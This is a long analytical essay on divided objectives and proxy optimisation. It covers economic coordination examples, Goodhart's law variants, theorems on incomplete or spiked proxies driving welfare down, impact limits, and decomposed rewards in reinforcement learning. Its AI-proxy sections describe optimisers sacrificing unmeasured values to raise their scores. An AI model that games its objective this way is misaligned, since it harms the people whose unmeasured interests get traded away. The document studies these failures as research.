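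Taking turns won't prevent this problem, because the offices were already doing that. Merging them will, but only if someone has decided how to weigh attendance against parking. If W gives two points for a shared day and one for separate days, a merged office picks a shared day and keeps it, while the separate offices average 1.5 points. Without a W, the merged office has two instructions that it can't follow at the same time.

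### Worse than doing nothing

If c = 3 in the aquifer example, pumping together does three times as much damage as before. Each office still pumps 4 and hits its target exactly, but W is now 32 − 48 = −16, below the 0 it would be if neither office pumped. The best achievable W is 16, when one office pumps 4 and the other pumps nothing.

When c is at most 2, the best plan is for each office to pump 8/(2 + c), which gives W = 64/(2 + c). When c is above 2, it is better for one office to work alone, which gives W = 16 whatever c is. Optimised separately, the two offices pump 4 each and W = 32 − 16c, which is also below the result of doing nothing when c is above 2. The loss has no limit like the 4/3 for roads, because the best W stays at 16 while the separate optimum falls by another 16 for every point added to c. Drivers bear some of the delay they cause, but the offices' measures leave out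 all of the damage, so the offices keep pumping 4 each however large it gets.

Giving both offices W as their objective doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When one office pumps y, the other's best amount is now 4 − 3y/2, or zero if that is negative. If both start at 4 and repeatedly adjust at the same moment to what the other is pumping, they alternate between 4 and 0. W then alternates between −16 and 0, so on average it is lower than if neither office had pumped at all.

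W is a potential for the two offices, but the guarantee this gives assumes that units move one at a time. If the irrigation office moves first, it stops pumping, 4 remains the city's best choice, and W reaches 16 at once. Taking turns therefore works here, but it could get stuck if homes counted slightly more than farms and the city moved first. The city would then close, and neither office could improve the outcome alone.

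Another possible remedy is for both offices to move only a tenth of the way towards their preferred amount each time. They then approach 1.6 each, and W approaches 12.8. At that point neither office can raise W by changing only its own output, but W rises by d² if one pumps d more and the other d less. This is a single-unit trap, a state that no unit can improve alone although a joint change would improve it. The state is unstable, because any small difference between the offices tends to grow until one of them has closed.

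### Agents with the same aim

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. The world is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, they are stuck at the worse outcome of 6, because either one pushing alone would lower it to 0. Both care only about making the world as good as possible, so the trap doesn't depend on private interests or faulty measures.

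Regan used the case against act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances. Both agents act rightly if both push, but they also act rightly if neither does, because pushing alone would lower the value from 6 to 0. The best joint result requires everyone to act rightly, since no one could improve on it by changing only their own act, but everyone acting rightly doesn't guarantee that result.

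J. L. Mackie had argued that this kind of case is easy, because two rational, well-meaning agents who know each other to be rational and well-meaning will both choose the best joint outcome. Regan agreed that they should both push, but denied that act-utilitarianism implies it. If Poof fails to push, the theory requires Whiff not to push either, whatever Whiff might reasonably have expected. If Whiff instead acts on expectations and thinks Poof will push with probability p, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is above 3/8. This supports Mackie when the two are strangers with no history. It gives his argument less support when two offices have left their buttons alone for years, because each has good evidence that the other won't push.

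The best plan can also require agents in the same position to act differently. In another of Regan's examples, the outcome is worth 3 if both agents push, 0 if neither does, and 4 if exactly one does. The best plan is therefore for only one to push. The aquifer at c = 3 likewise required identical agents to act differently.

A coordinator who tries to get people to cooperate by giving each participant an equal share of the credit for the joint result can draw in people who aren't needed or fail to draw in people who are. Regan found both problems when he considered this idea, which he attributed to Peter Singer and others. Suppose that any sixty of a hundred agents can together produce a benefit of 110, that further participants add nothing, and that anyone who stays out produces 1 alone. If ninety-nine have joined, the last agent's share would be 1.1, so the last agent joins too, and the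 1 that agent would have produced alone is lost. If the joint benefit is instead 50 and fifty-nine have joined, the sixtieth agent's share would be only about 0.83, so the sixtieth stays out and the whole 50 is lost.

Judging each agent by the difference they make avoids both mistakes, but agents can still get stuck at a worse outcome. If sixty agents working together produce a joint benefit of 110 and each agent working alone produces 1, then sixty together and forty alone produce 150, while a hundred alone produce 100. But if everyone starts alone, each of the first fifty-nine to join the group lowers the total by 1.

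Derek Parfit discussed a different way for aims to fail in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called aims collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully does what best serves their own aims, those aims are worse served than if nobody had. Divided objectives can easily have this property. Suppose a housing office and a clinic each have a spare day of staff time. Each can use it to add 3 points to its own measure by helping its own clients, or 5 points to the other's measure by helping the other's clients, perhaps because nurses already visit the people with damp homes. If each helps its own clients, both score 3, although both could have scored 5. Giving both offices the total as their aim removes this problem, because adding 5 beats adding 3 whatever the other office does. It doesn't solve Regan's case, because Whiff and Poof already share an aim.

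In Regan's own solution, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. If Poof is willing, both push. If Poof has decided against pushing for some unrelated reason, Whiff doesn't push either, so they still get the 6. Regan proved that a theory cannot guarantee the best result for whatever group follows it if it only tells agents which acts to choose. It must also require a way of deciding. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, draws a more moderate conclusion from the same kind of problem, that reasons for individuals and reasons for teams are both fundamental.

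This answers the philosophical question convincingly, but it assumes that the agents can find out who is cooperating. An organisation would probably have to set up communication between offices, which the split was supposed to make unnecessary. A commenter on the online essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* suggests looking for outcomes that no set of players could improve by changing their choices together. When all the players share one W, only the best joint outcome passes this test, but checking every set of players is as hard as solving the undivided problem.

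Partial searches take much less computation. Thirty units with four options each have 90 possible changes by one unit and 3,915 by two units at once, compared with about 10<sup>18</sup> complete plans. A search over pairs immediately finds the better plan for Whiff and Poof, but it doesn't help Regan's hundred agents, because sixty of them must change together.

Traps of this kind can also appear when no one is trying to cooperate. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies online services that retrain their models on their current users, while users drift towards the service that suits them best. Each service tries to reduce the average error among its own users, and each group of users tries to reduce its own error. When one side holds still, the other side's changes reduce the total error across all users,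 so the separate aims are largely compatible. Dean and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the state with the lowest possible total error is a stable equilibrium.

The best arrangement need not be the only one that neither readers nor services can improve by acting alone. Suppose four equally large groups of readers want articles of length 0 or 4 and of difficulty 0 or 1, one group for each combination, and measure error by squared distance. If one service offers articles of length 0 and another offers articles of length 4, both at difficulty 0.5, the average error is 0.25. If both instead offer articles of length 2, one at difficulty 0 and the other at difficulty 1, the average error is 4. Yet no group gains by switching, and neither service can reduce the error for its current readers by retraining.

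### The second best

So far every unit has been free to adjust, but a law, a contract or a minister's promise often keeps one part of a system at the wrong setting. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when one of the conditions for an optimum cannot be met, the remaining conditions are in general no longer desirable, even if they can still be met.

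For example, drivers might choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it. The tunnel takes half an hour plus half the share of drivers who use it, which is 1 − x/2 hours. Without tolls, drivers settle where the two times are equal, with two thirds of them on the bridge, and everybody spends 40 minutes. Total delay is lowest when drivers split evenly. The rule that worked for the two roads, charging each driver for the delay they cause others, produces this split. The toll is the money value of half an hour on the bridge and a quarter of an hour in the tunnel.

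Now suppose the law forbids charging on the bridge. The tunnel authority can still follow its old rule and charge its own drivers for the delay they cause, but the charge pushes some drivers onto the bridge, where they do more harm.

| Charges | Share on the bridge | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 40 minutes |
| Both, at the delay caused | 1/2 | 37.5 minutes |
| Tunnel only, at the delay caused | 3/4 | 43.1 minutes |
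| Tunnel drivers are paid a quarter of an hour's worth | 1/2 | 37.5 minutes |

The correct rule for the tunnel has the opposite sign from the old one. If the situation is reversed, with a free tunnel and a charge on the bridge, the old rule lowers the average from 40 minutes to 38.4. A charge worth half an hour is still too high, though, and the best charge is worth a quarter of an hour. So the theorem shows that the tunnel authority can't tell whether the old rule helps or harms without finding out what is happening on the bridge.

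Separable objectives avoid this problem. In the aquifer with c = 0 and plenty of water, the city office should pump 4 however much the irrigation office pumps. With c = 1, if the irrigation office has a contract to pump 4, the city should cut back from the planner's 8/3 to 2. Hylland and Zeckhauser use the same logic when they advise pursuing fairness in programmes as well if taxes are decided independently.

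### Matching instruments to targets

In the early 1960s the economist Robert Mundell studied how a country with a fixed exchange rate can keep domestic demand at the right level and its international payments in balance. The finance ministry sets public spending and the central bank sets the interest rate. Both instruments affect both targets, and someone has to decide which office is responsible for which target. This problem arises even when a good joint solution exists and each office can hit its target exactly.

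Let g and r be the distances of spending and the interest rate from the values that would meet both targets, and suppose that

$$\text{demand gap} = g - r, \qquad \text{payments gap} = 3r - g.$$

Spending raises demand and imports. A higher interest rate lowers demand and therefore imports, and it also attracts money from abroad, so it affects payments more than demand.

If the ministry is responsible for demand and the bank for payments, the ministry closes its gap by setting g = r and the bank closes its own by setting r = g/3. Starting from r = 3, the ministry sets g to 3, the bank sets r to 1, the ministry sets g to 1, the bank sets r to 1/3, and both values quickly approach zero. If the targets are swapped, the bank sets r = g to fix demand and the ministry sets g = 3r to fix payments. Starting from r = 1, the ministry sets g to 3, the bank sets r to 3, the ministry sets g to 9, and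 both values grow without limit. Each office closes its own gap completely whenever it acts in both cases, so measuring each office's gap only just after it acts wouldn't distinguish the two systems.

Taking turns doesn't help here, because the offices already do that. Smaller steps don't help either, because with the wrong pairing they only make the gaps grow more slowly. Each round multiplies the errors by the product of the two side effects divided by the product of the two intended effects, which is 1/3 for the good pairing and 3 for the bad one. Mundell's rule is to pair each instrument with the target on which it has the greatest relative influence. This requires much less of a coordinator than setting correct prices, because the coordinator only has to compare ratios. A merged office that solved both equations together would reach the answer in one step, but it would need to know the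 actual numbers. With more than two offices, the comparison gets harder because side effects can pass through several offices before returning to the one where they started.

Separately optimised parts can fail together even when a central unit coordinates them. Davis and Whitford (1986), in *On the Nonoptimality of Three-Level Goal Programming Composition Models*, examined six models of organisations with a central unit, managers and operating units. The managers send the central unit prices or reports of missed goals, and it revises their goals in response. Each manager considers only one term of the organisation's overall objective, so nobody is responsible for optimising the whole sum. Davis and Whitford constructed a simple problem on which all six procedures could end at a plan that wasn't the best. They attributed the failures to ties, where several solutions or sets of prices were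 equally correct and the procedure happened to use an unhelpful one, rather than to the division into levels.

A tie between equally correct valuations can make the combined plan fail, as an example with two workshops shows. Workshop A has one worker and one machine, which together produce 5. Workshop B has neither, but would produce 10 with the same pair. Neither resource produces anything without the other, so any division of the pair's value between them is correct. Suppose A reports that its worker is worth 0 and its machine 5, while B reports 10 for a worker and 0 for a machine. A centre that gives each resource to the higher bidder moves the worker to B and leaves the machine at A, so output falls to zero. A now needs a worker and B needs a machine, so the centre swaps them, and it repeats the swap in every later round. Averaging the plans over many rounds, as Kornai and Liptak did,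 would damp these swings.

If the centre treated the worker and the machine as a single item, one move would raise output to 10. But whoever decides what counts as a single item has considerable power. Amendola and Settepanella (2018), in *Modularity and Optimality in Social Choice*, build on a model in which a society votes on bundles of choices that affect one another, such as where to spend an evening, when and with whom. An authority that can't vote but can rearrange the bundles may be able to determine the result. By choosing the right bundles, it can bring about some outcomes from any starting point, though others win only if the voting starts from a suitable point.

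## Models of values that no sub-objective mentions

In the road and button cases, the trouble came from effects that units had on one another, but the wetland beside the aquifer suffered only because neither office's sub-objective included it. Researchers have studied such omissions mostly in connection with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

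### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its statistical link to the goal.

Noise alone can cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose a hundred offices each try out many programmes and keep the one with the best trial result. Each result equals the programme's true effect plus a random error. If effects and errors follow the same bell curve around zero, a programme that scores 4 has an expected effect of 2. The errors don't cancel when a coordinator adds up the hundred results, because every office chose its programme partly because of an error in the programme's favour.

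Picking the top scorer is still the best choice in this case, but that depends on how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares several distributions and suggests that harder selection keeps helping when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder selection becomes useless and eventually lowers the expected value of the goal.

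Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the proxy. A county might judge its irrigation office by water delivered, because harvests rose with water in every year on record. If all those years were fairly dry, an office that doubles its deliveries may waterlog the fields.

In causal Goodhart, the intervention changes the relationship it relies on. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind. Dividing the job among districts probably makes this worse, since each district will use the same map to choose its windiest ridge without allowing for windmills in neighbouring districts.

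Adversarial Goodhart happens when someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A coordinator who hands out sub-objectives creates the same risk, because each unit then gains from a high score whether or not W rises. This has happened many times in hospitals and schools with targets. One unit can also exploit another's proxy. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) cites electricity markets in which a program sets prices by known criteria. A power plant owner can time maintenance to move those prices, as Enron legally did.

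### Failures that need several optimisers

Manheim's paper is mainly about failures that no unit could cause or notice alone. In what he calls accidental steering, several units together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. One of his models has a threshold. Suppose ten fishing districts share a stock that collapses if the total catch exceeds 100. Welfare equals the total catch if that is 100 or less, and minus the total catch if it is more. Each district sees only its own catch. If each catches 9, welfare is 90. If one district raises its catch to 11, welfare rises to 92, so a trial in one district would look like a success. If all ten do the same, the total catch is 110 and welfare falls to −110, although every district's own catch has risen.

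Units can also clash when they need the same resource. In Manheim's model of resource contention, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and use whatever money is left to exploit their share. Two research groups with 10 each split the resource equally whether both bid 1 or both bid 5, but bidding 5 leaves each with 5 for research instead of 9. Manheim compares this to scientists who spend their time applying for grants.

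Manheim's other three failure modes involve an opponent, who can exploit the gaps in a victim's model, feed the victim false or selected data, or take control of the system the victim runs on. In 2018, Manheim thought the failures seen by then had done little damage because the agents were rudimentary, and he expected worse from more sophisticated ones.

### What happens to an unmentioned attribute

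Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when leaving something out of a proxy is certain to do harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and W rises with each of them. An agent maximises a proxy that includes only J < L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. They assume only that every state the agent passes through is feasible and that the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value.

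Their example is a website that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is their sum, and users' limited attention constrains the squares:

$$W = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4, \qquad s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2 \le 100.$$

The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose every floor is zero and the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. If the agent raises the first two attributes equally by drawing equally on the last two, welfare changes as follows.

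| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works very well for the first half of the path. After (5, 5, 5, 5), each further gain is smaller than the loss it causes, and at the end the agent gives up the last 2 points of diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14 points.

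Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers the last row. If the state settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If diversity had settled above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase revenue, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy would not yet have been at its maximum.

The size of the loss depends on how low the floors are. Squares cannot show this, because a negative attribute would use up resources again, so this example uses a constraint from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*. Welfare is x + y, the proxy is x, and a state is feasible if 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. With a floor of 0 for y, the agent ends at x = 4.25 and welfare is 4.25. Lowering the floor to −4 raises x only to 4.32, and welfare falls to 0.32. With a floor of −10, welfare is −5.7. However far y falls, x stays below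 4.33, so almost all of any further drop in y is a loss of welfare.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition for losses without limit. For every welfare level u, the set of feasible states (ignoring the floors) where W is at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, a low enough floor on an unmentioned attribute guarantees that optimisation will push welfare to u or below.

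One direction of the proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those where W is at least u, which exists because the set of such states is compact. If the floor is low enough, the agent can lower an unmentioned attribute a little further, spend the freed resources on a mentioned one, and get a higher score. No state where W is at least u scores this high, so the agent must end up where W is below u. For the other direction, if the set is not compact, some attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while W repeatedly returns to at least u. One can then build a proxy that rewards exactly this movement, so optimising it does not necessarily push W below u. Diminishing returns are a typical source of compactness. The set is compact if W and C are sums of separate terms, every attribute has a minimum marginal cost, and the welfare gained per unit of resource falls towards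 zero as an attribute grows.

Neth points out that the theorem doesn't show that optimisation makes things worse than they are now. If Neth's example starts at (2, 2) with y's floor at 0, maximising x raises welfare from 4 to 4.25, because y reaches its floor before welfare can fall below 4. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any W with a worst possible value, although proxies can obviously fail when W ranges from 0 to 1.

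Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, requires some unmentioned attribute to be above its floor today, and every feasible state where it is at its floor to be worse than today. Given Theorem 1, maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than at the start. This seems to explain better why people worry about proxies, but the condition is stronger than necessary. The website doesn't meet it for diversity, since a site with no diversity could still reach 17.3 by dividing everything equally among the other three attributes. The website still ends at 14.1, because the agent reduces well-being too.

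### Many units instead of one agent

Theorem 1 carries over to divided objectives if the units' sub-objectives together omit something of value and at least one unit can sacrifice it to improve its own sub-objective. Suppose one team works on revenue and another on engagement, and either can improve its own metric by cutting diversity. The teams cannot reach a stable state while any diversity is left. By compactness, diversity has a lowest value among feasible states where W is at least u, so if the floor on diversity is below that value, W ends up below u.

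The second condition is easier to overlook. Suppose management fixes the attention available to the revenue and engagement teams at 1 each, measured in squares, and reserves the other 98 for diversity and well-being. Diversity and well-being then both stay at 7, though neither is any team's objective. But this requires someone with the authority to keep the teams away from the reserve, and nobody had that authority in the wetland example.

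One remedy is to give every attribute its own unit, but the units' budgets then determine how much each attribute counts. A unit with a budget of r out of the website's 100 can bring its attribute to √r, so equal budgets of 25 give W = 20. With budgets of 49, 49, 1 and 1, the site ends at (7, 7, 1, 1) and W is 16. A single agent would choose the same state if it counted revenue and engagement seven times as heavily as diversity and well-being, a ratio that, as in the drought example, no one may have intended.

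*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm a proxy can do when it includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The paper proves that, when the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on the frontier. In the website example, the worst points are (10, 0, 0, 0) and the other states with everything in one attribute, where W is 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes with very bad weights can therefore do more harm than one that omits two of them.

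*National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law* argues that a government that wants to maximise life satisfaction may spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support if people's answers to a survey question give too little weight to the future, to foreigners or to income. The paper cites some evidence of such a bias. In hypothetical choices, people were more likely to pick an option with a higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied.

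*When Goodharting is optimal*, an online essay, argues that small errors in the weights do little harm if the frontier is rounded and a lot if it is flat. On the website the frontier is rounded. If two attributes share 50 of the 100 and an agent gives one of them 10 per cent too much weight, it chooses amounts of 5.23 and 4.76, and their sum falls only from 10 to 9.99. Suppose instead that the two amounts must add up to 10, and that welfare has diminishing returns, with W = √a + √b. An agent that maximises 1.1a + b puts everything into a, and W falls from 4.47 to 3.16. With fixed budgets, a coordinator can make the budget for a 10 per cent larger than the budget for b and still get 4.47. Splitting the work by budget can therefore be safer than giving one agent slightly wrong weights.

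### Paying for the part that one can measure

The same problem arises when the units are people, except that people will usually do some work without being paid for each piece of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested.

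In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for an extra hour of the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, which comes from the agent's cost of effort, is the time the agent takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. Suppose an hour on tested skills is worth 10 and an hour on curiosity is worth 8. If each extra hour on tested skills displaces half an hour on curiosity, the rate should be 6. If it displaces a full hour, the rate should be 2. If the two activities help each other, the fraction is negative and the rate should be above 10. Noise in the measure lowers the rate further when the agent dislikes risk.

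Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that offering no incentive can be best. A builder renovating a house can spend attention on finishing on time, which the owner can measure, or on care and good advice, which the owner can't. Suppose the job is worthless without any care, and the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, divided however the owner asks. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality moves all the builder's attention to it. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result depends on the builder's willingness to follow instructions, which the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model lacks.

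Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their theory could explain some puzzling contracts, such as those at McDonald's and Burger King. The companies took at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties from franchisees, who therefore had a strong incentive to sell. But managers of the 30 per cent or so of stores that the companies owned typically got no explicit incentive. A franchisee who neglects the store's long-term value bears the loss, whereas the company would bear it if a manager on commission did the same.

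Their final result favours splitting. When an employer divides many small tasks between two equally able workers, the easily measured tasks should go into one job and the rest into the other. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything hard to measure, and the second can have weak ones. A school could apply this by having different teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking, though it would still have to value the teaching of higher-level thinking enough to pay for it.

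### Nearly correct objectives

Cross and colleagues prove that a coordinator cannot guarantee safety by checking that each proxy agrees with W almost everywhere. They represent the states of the world as points in a cube with any number of dimensions. W and the proxy are both continuous and run from 0 to 1. An examiner samples states from some fixed probability density, and the proxy passes the check if the probability that it differs from W by more than α is below β. For every W, and for every α and β above zero, some proxy passes the check, yet optimising it harder and harder drives expected welfare to its minimum.

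The proof makes such a proxy by copying W almost everywhere and adding a thin spike that gives the worst state the top score. The spike can be made thin enough to pass however strict the examiner is. The paper's railway example shows the same thing with only four states. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent sets a switch for each. It is best if both go straight, one turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash. A proxy that ranks the crash first and is right about the other three states is catastrophic. With twenty switches there are over a million states, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them could still rank a crash first. In the two-train case, the crash also comes from an interaction between the switches, so someone who tested each switch with the other set to straight would find only delays.

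Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned with what people want. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy, which their model does not include. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as a guarantee, but it does little to show that every imperfect target would lead to disaster.

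### Updating the proxy and limiting impact

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy doesn't mention. If the proxy also values the mentioned attributes exactly as W does in the current state, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in W. This is safe, but it achieves nothing on the website, because the starting point (1, 1, 7, 7) already uses all 100 units and the agent can't raise the first two attributes without taking from the others.

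The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the welfare gained per unit of resource spent on it. On the website this is 1/(2s), which starts at 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being. They prove that a proxy made from the most sensitive attributes raises W while the state stays close to where it began and the agent wastes nothing. People must then measure again and choose a new proxy. On the website, people could keep the same two attributes until the site reached (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal, and then switch the agent off. If the agent can be wasteful, it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

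Combining the remedies works best. At each step the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. Trading off diversity against revenue moves that pair from (1, 7) to (5, 5) and brings W to 18. Doing the same with well-being and engagement brings W to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible state when W is concave and C is convex. It closely resembles how Kornai and Liptak's planners moved labour to the sectors that reported the highest shadow prices, and it requires as much information.

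Neth objects that anyone who can measure every attribute and its effect on W hardly needs a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether W is rising or falling, but even that can be hard. On the website, raising revenue and engagement each from 5 to 6 lowers W by only 0.5, which would be easy to miss, and raising them to 7 lowers it by another 3.5. Neth adds that something other than the optimisation may have caused the decline. With many units, the coordinator also has to work out which of them to stop.

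A coordinator can also limit how hard the units optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying its proxy. For a less capable agent, some proxy improves on the status quo even if it contains little information about what people want. Cross and colleagues favour quantilisers, which pick at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of always taking the best.

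Manheim thinks that such limits can keep a unit from accidentally overoptimising but don't prevent failures that arise when units interact. In the fishery, a cap of 11 on each district's catch would not have helped, because the stock collapses when all ten districts reach it. The cap has to apply to the total, and the districts' own figures don't show where the threshold lies.

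## Experiments with learning agents whose reward is divided

In the fishery and website examples, every unit already knew how to raise its own score. A learning agent has to discover this by trial and error. Small tasks are quicker to learn than large ones, which gives designers another reason to split the agent's reward. The best-known experiments date from the late 1990s to 2018 and use mazes, video games and other simulated worlds.

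### Two doors to one goal

MAXQ, a method that Thomas Dietterich introduced in 1998, splits a task into subtasks. A programmer defines the subtasks and decides when each one ends, and the agent learns a policy for each. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2008) illustrates the method's main drawback with a robot that loses a point for every move. The robot starts in the left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. One subtask is to leave the left room, and the other is to reach the goal.

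Suppose the robot starts 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower one. The exit subtask sends it through the lower door, and the whole trip takes 9 moves, compared with 7 through the upper door. Dietterich calls the 9-move policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of any subtasks below it. The 7-move policy is hierarchically optimal, meaning that no policy consistent with the programmer's division does better. The two can differ only because the exit subtask can end in more than one place.

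The programmer can fix the problem by adding a penalty of 2 points for leaving by the upper door and 6 for the lower one. The totals are then 5 + 2 = 7 for the upper door and 3 + 6 = 9 for the lower, so the exit subtask picks the upper door. But these penalties depend on the right-hand room, which the exit subtask was supposed to ignore. In 1995, Dean and Lin described a procedure that starts from guessed penalties, solves the subtasks, and updates the penalties from the result. It converges to the hierarchically optimal policy, but, like Kornai and Liptak's planning rounds, it has to solve the parts repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, show that an agent often doesn't need to store a separate value for every exit, because it can build these values from ones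 learned at higher levels.

A small mistake in defining a subtask can do much more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer says that the right-room subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from most of that room. The robot therefore goes back through the door, which completes the subtask, then leaves the left room, which completes the left-room subtask, and repeats this cycle forever. Counting only the goal as success easily fixes this, but Dietterich warned that such errors are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

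Designers accept these risks because a subtask that ignores its context is easy to reuse. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a robot that has learned the quickest way out of a room can use that route whatever its destination. A MAXQ designer can add the destination to the subtask where it matters. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than learning the whole task undivided when each subtask could ignore irrelevant facts. He also improved the finished policy by letting the agent reconsider at every move instead of waiting for a subtask to end.

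### Advisers that each expect to be in charge

Designers can also split the reward by component, so that one sub-agent learns about fuel, for example, and another about safety. In Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), each sub-agent reports a Q-value for every available action, which is the total reward the sub-agent expects if the agent takes that action now and then follows some policy π. An arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

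If all the sub-agents assume the same π, the sum is exactly right. The total reward is the sum of its components, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where s is the current situation and a is the action. The sub-agents should therefore value the policy that the arbiter actually follows. A learning rule called Sarsa makes them do this, because it updates each estimate using the action that the agent really takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole system then reaches a globally optimal policy.

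The more common rule, Q-learning, updates each estimate using whichever next action is best for that sub-agent. Each sub-agent then values a future in which it makes all the decisions. These futures can't all happen, and

$$\sum_i \max_a Q_i(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a).$$

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every sub-agent. Otherwise, the arbiter overestimates the value of situations in which the sub-agents disagree. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the warning that Q-learning on each component leads to a suboptimal policy.

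Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) found in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that this error can stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose there are two goals worth 1 each, the game ends when the agent reaches either, and a reward loses a tenth of its value for every step of delay. Going to the first goal scores 1 from its adviser and 0 from the other. Staying put scores 0.9 from the first adviser, which assumes that the agent will go to the first goal on the next step, and 0.9 from the second, which assumes that it will go to the second. The total for staying is 1.8, compared with 1 for going to either goal, so the arbiter chooses to stay. The totals are the same on every later step, so the agent stays forever and earns nothing. If the advisers instead valued the policy the agent actually follows, they would give staying a score of 0, and the agent would leave at once.

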